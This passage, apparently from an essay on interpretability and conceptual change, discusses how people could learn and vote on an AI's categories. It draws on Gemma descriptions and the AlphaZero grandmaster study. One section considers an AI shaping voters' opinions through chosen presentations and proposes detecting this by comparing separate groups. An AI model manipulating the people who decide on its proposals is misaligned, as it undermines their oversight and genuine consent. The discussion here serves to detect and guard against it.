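The long descriptions did almost as well as the new words on average, while single synonyms did badly. This is encouraging, because Gemma had only seen examples of the answers, never a description of them. But the test shows only that a description affects Gemma, not that a person who reads it will understand the category. The description for wrong answers was an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters, or to leave sentences unfinished. That produced wrong answers, but a reader would think the category was gibberish, when the training examples were simply incorrect. The descriptions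 are also not purely Gemma's account of itself, because Gemini wrote them by summarising Gemma's answers to a questionnaire.

People could check the results because all seven categories are styles of answering they already understood. A category of metals that only an AI could recognise would be much harder to check. Cappelen and Dever suggest that people might learn an AI's category from examples, as children learn "dog". They add that even a complete list of the category's members might not reveal what those members have in common.

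Introducing a new word suits both the second and third positions, but it fails if people stop distinguishing the new word from the old one. Traders who dealt in both gold and gold-M might drop the "M" for convenience, and "gold" would come to mean the AI's category without anyone having decided that it should.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Experts could check an AI with their own judgment if they could learn its categories well enough to apply them. The best evidence that they can learn them comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters who had all won world championship titles.

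An earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), explains how the researchers found the concepts. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of AlphaZero's internal activity, and searched for directions that explained why it preferred one sequence of moves to another. They kept a concept only if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, and only if another AI that didn't know the concept could learn and use it.

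Schut and colleagues then turned each concept into chess puzzles. In one position, most players would capture with a rook on the side of the board where the kings usually shelter. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to regroup its pieces on the other side. The four grandmasters first tried to find the best moves on their own, then studied AlphaZero's moves and took another test. All of them improved, and their comments suggested that they understood AlphaZero's plans.

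The study tested only four players, and they may have improved partly because they had become used to the puzzles. They were also among the strongest players in the world, so we can infer little from the result about ordinary players. Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that another AI could learn, which may have removed the strangest ones. They report that the remaining concepts often combined familiar chess ideas in ways that went against traditional principles. Such concepts are less alien than a category that uses no human ideas.

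The study used AlphaZero's moves as the correct answers. A higher score therefore means that a grandmaster had learned to choose as AlphaZero does, not that the grandmaster could tell when AlphaZero is wrong. In chess, AlphaZero's moves are easy to check, because anyone can play out a position and see who wins, and the rules determine what counts as winning. Chemists who learned to sort metals as an AI does would need a similar check, such as measuring melting points or conductivity. Without one, they might only have learned to repeat the AI's mistakes.

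Teaching suits the second position best because it gives the experts evidence they can weigh for themselves. It could also help people who want human usage to remain the standard, since chemists who can recognise the AI's category can make an informed decision about whether to call it gold.

### Letting people decide on changes

Such decisions need a procedure. If the AI presented its label for the 15 unusual samples as a proposal, chemists, jewellers and others who use the word "gold" could openly accept or reject it, as astronomers did with Pluto. Each change would have a date, so readers of older records would know what the words meant at the time and wouldn't mark old statements wrong by a later standard.

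A vote is worth less if the AI has shaped the voters' opinions. Christiano and colleagues describe someone who watches a cleverly chosen advertisement and decides, five years later, to devote their life to making paperclips. Nothing in their reasoning looks wrong, but they would almost certainly have reached a different conclusion if they had watched any of the other advertisements that seemed equally harmless at the time. Christiano and colleagues propose looking for manipulation by comparing such alternatives, though they admit that making this precise involves many complications.

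A simple version would work for words. Examiners could give the same facts about the 15 samples to several groups of chemists, in different orders and with different explanations, and keep the groups apart until each had decided. If every group accepted the change, the facts had probably persuaded them. If only the group that heard the AI's own presentation did, the presentation had probably persuaded that group.

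Reviewing every change to a classification can take years. The Genome Taxonomy Database reclassified about 55,000 bacterial genomes, and a committee that spent ten minutes on each would have needed over four years of full-time meetings. In practice, people would have to approve general rules and check a random sample of the results. To do that, they would need to understand the rules, such as how much two groups may differ before they count as separate families.

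Delay does less harm than it seems to, because people can act on an AI's findings before they decide what the old word covers. If an AI found a group of patients who responded to a drug, doctors could test the drug on that group under a new name while they debated whether the patients had arthritis. Delay does more harm where laws or insurance policies use the old word. A patient whose insurer pays only for "arthritis" treatment would have to wait for the decision.

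Sometimes no human will be able to follow the AI's reasons, even with years of teaching. People could still give the AI's category a new word and use instruments to test whether the category was useful, much as patients took aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked. A community might nevertheless vote to let the AI decide what counts as gold, perhaps because its categories had proved so useful. If the community voted to call gold whatever the AI called gold from then on, its consent would be genuine, but the AI's future reports about what is gold would be true by definition. If it instead adopted the AI's classification of particular samples on a particular date, those samples would become a fixed standard, and the AI could be wrong about them the next day.
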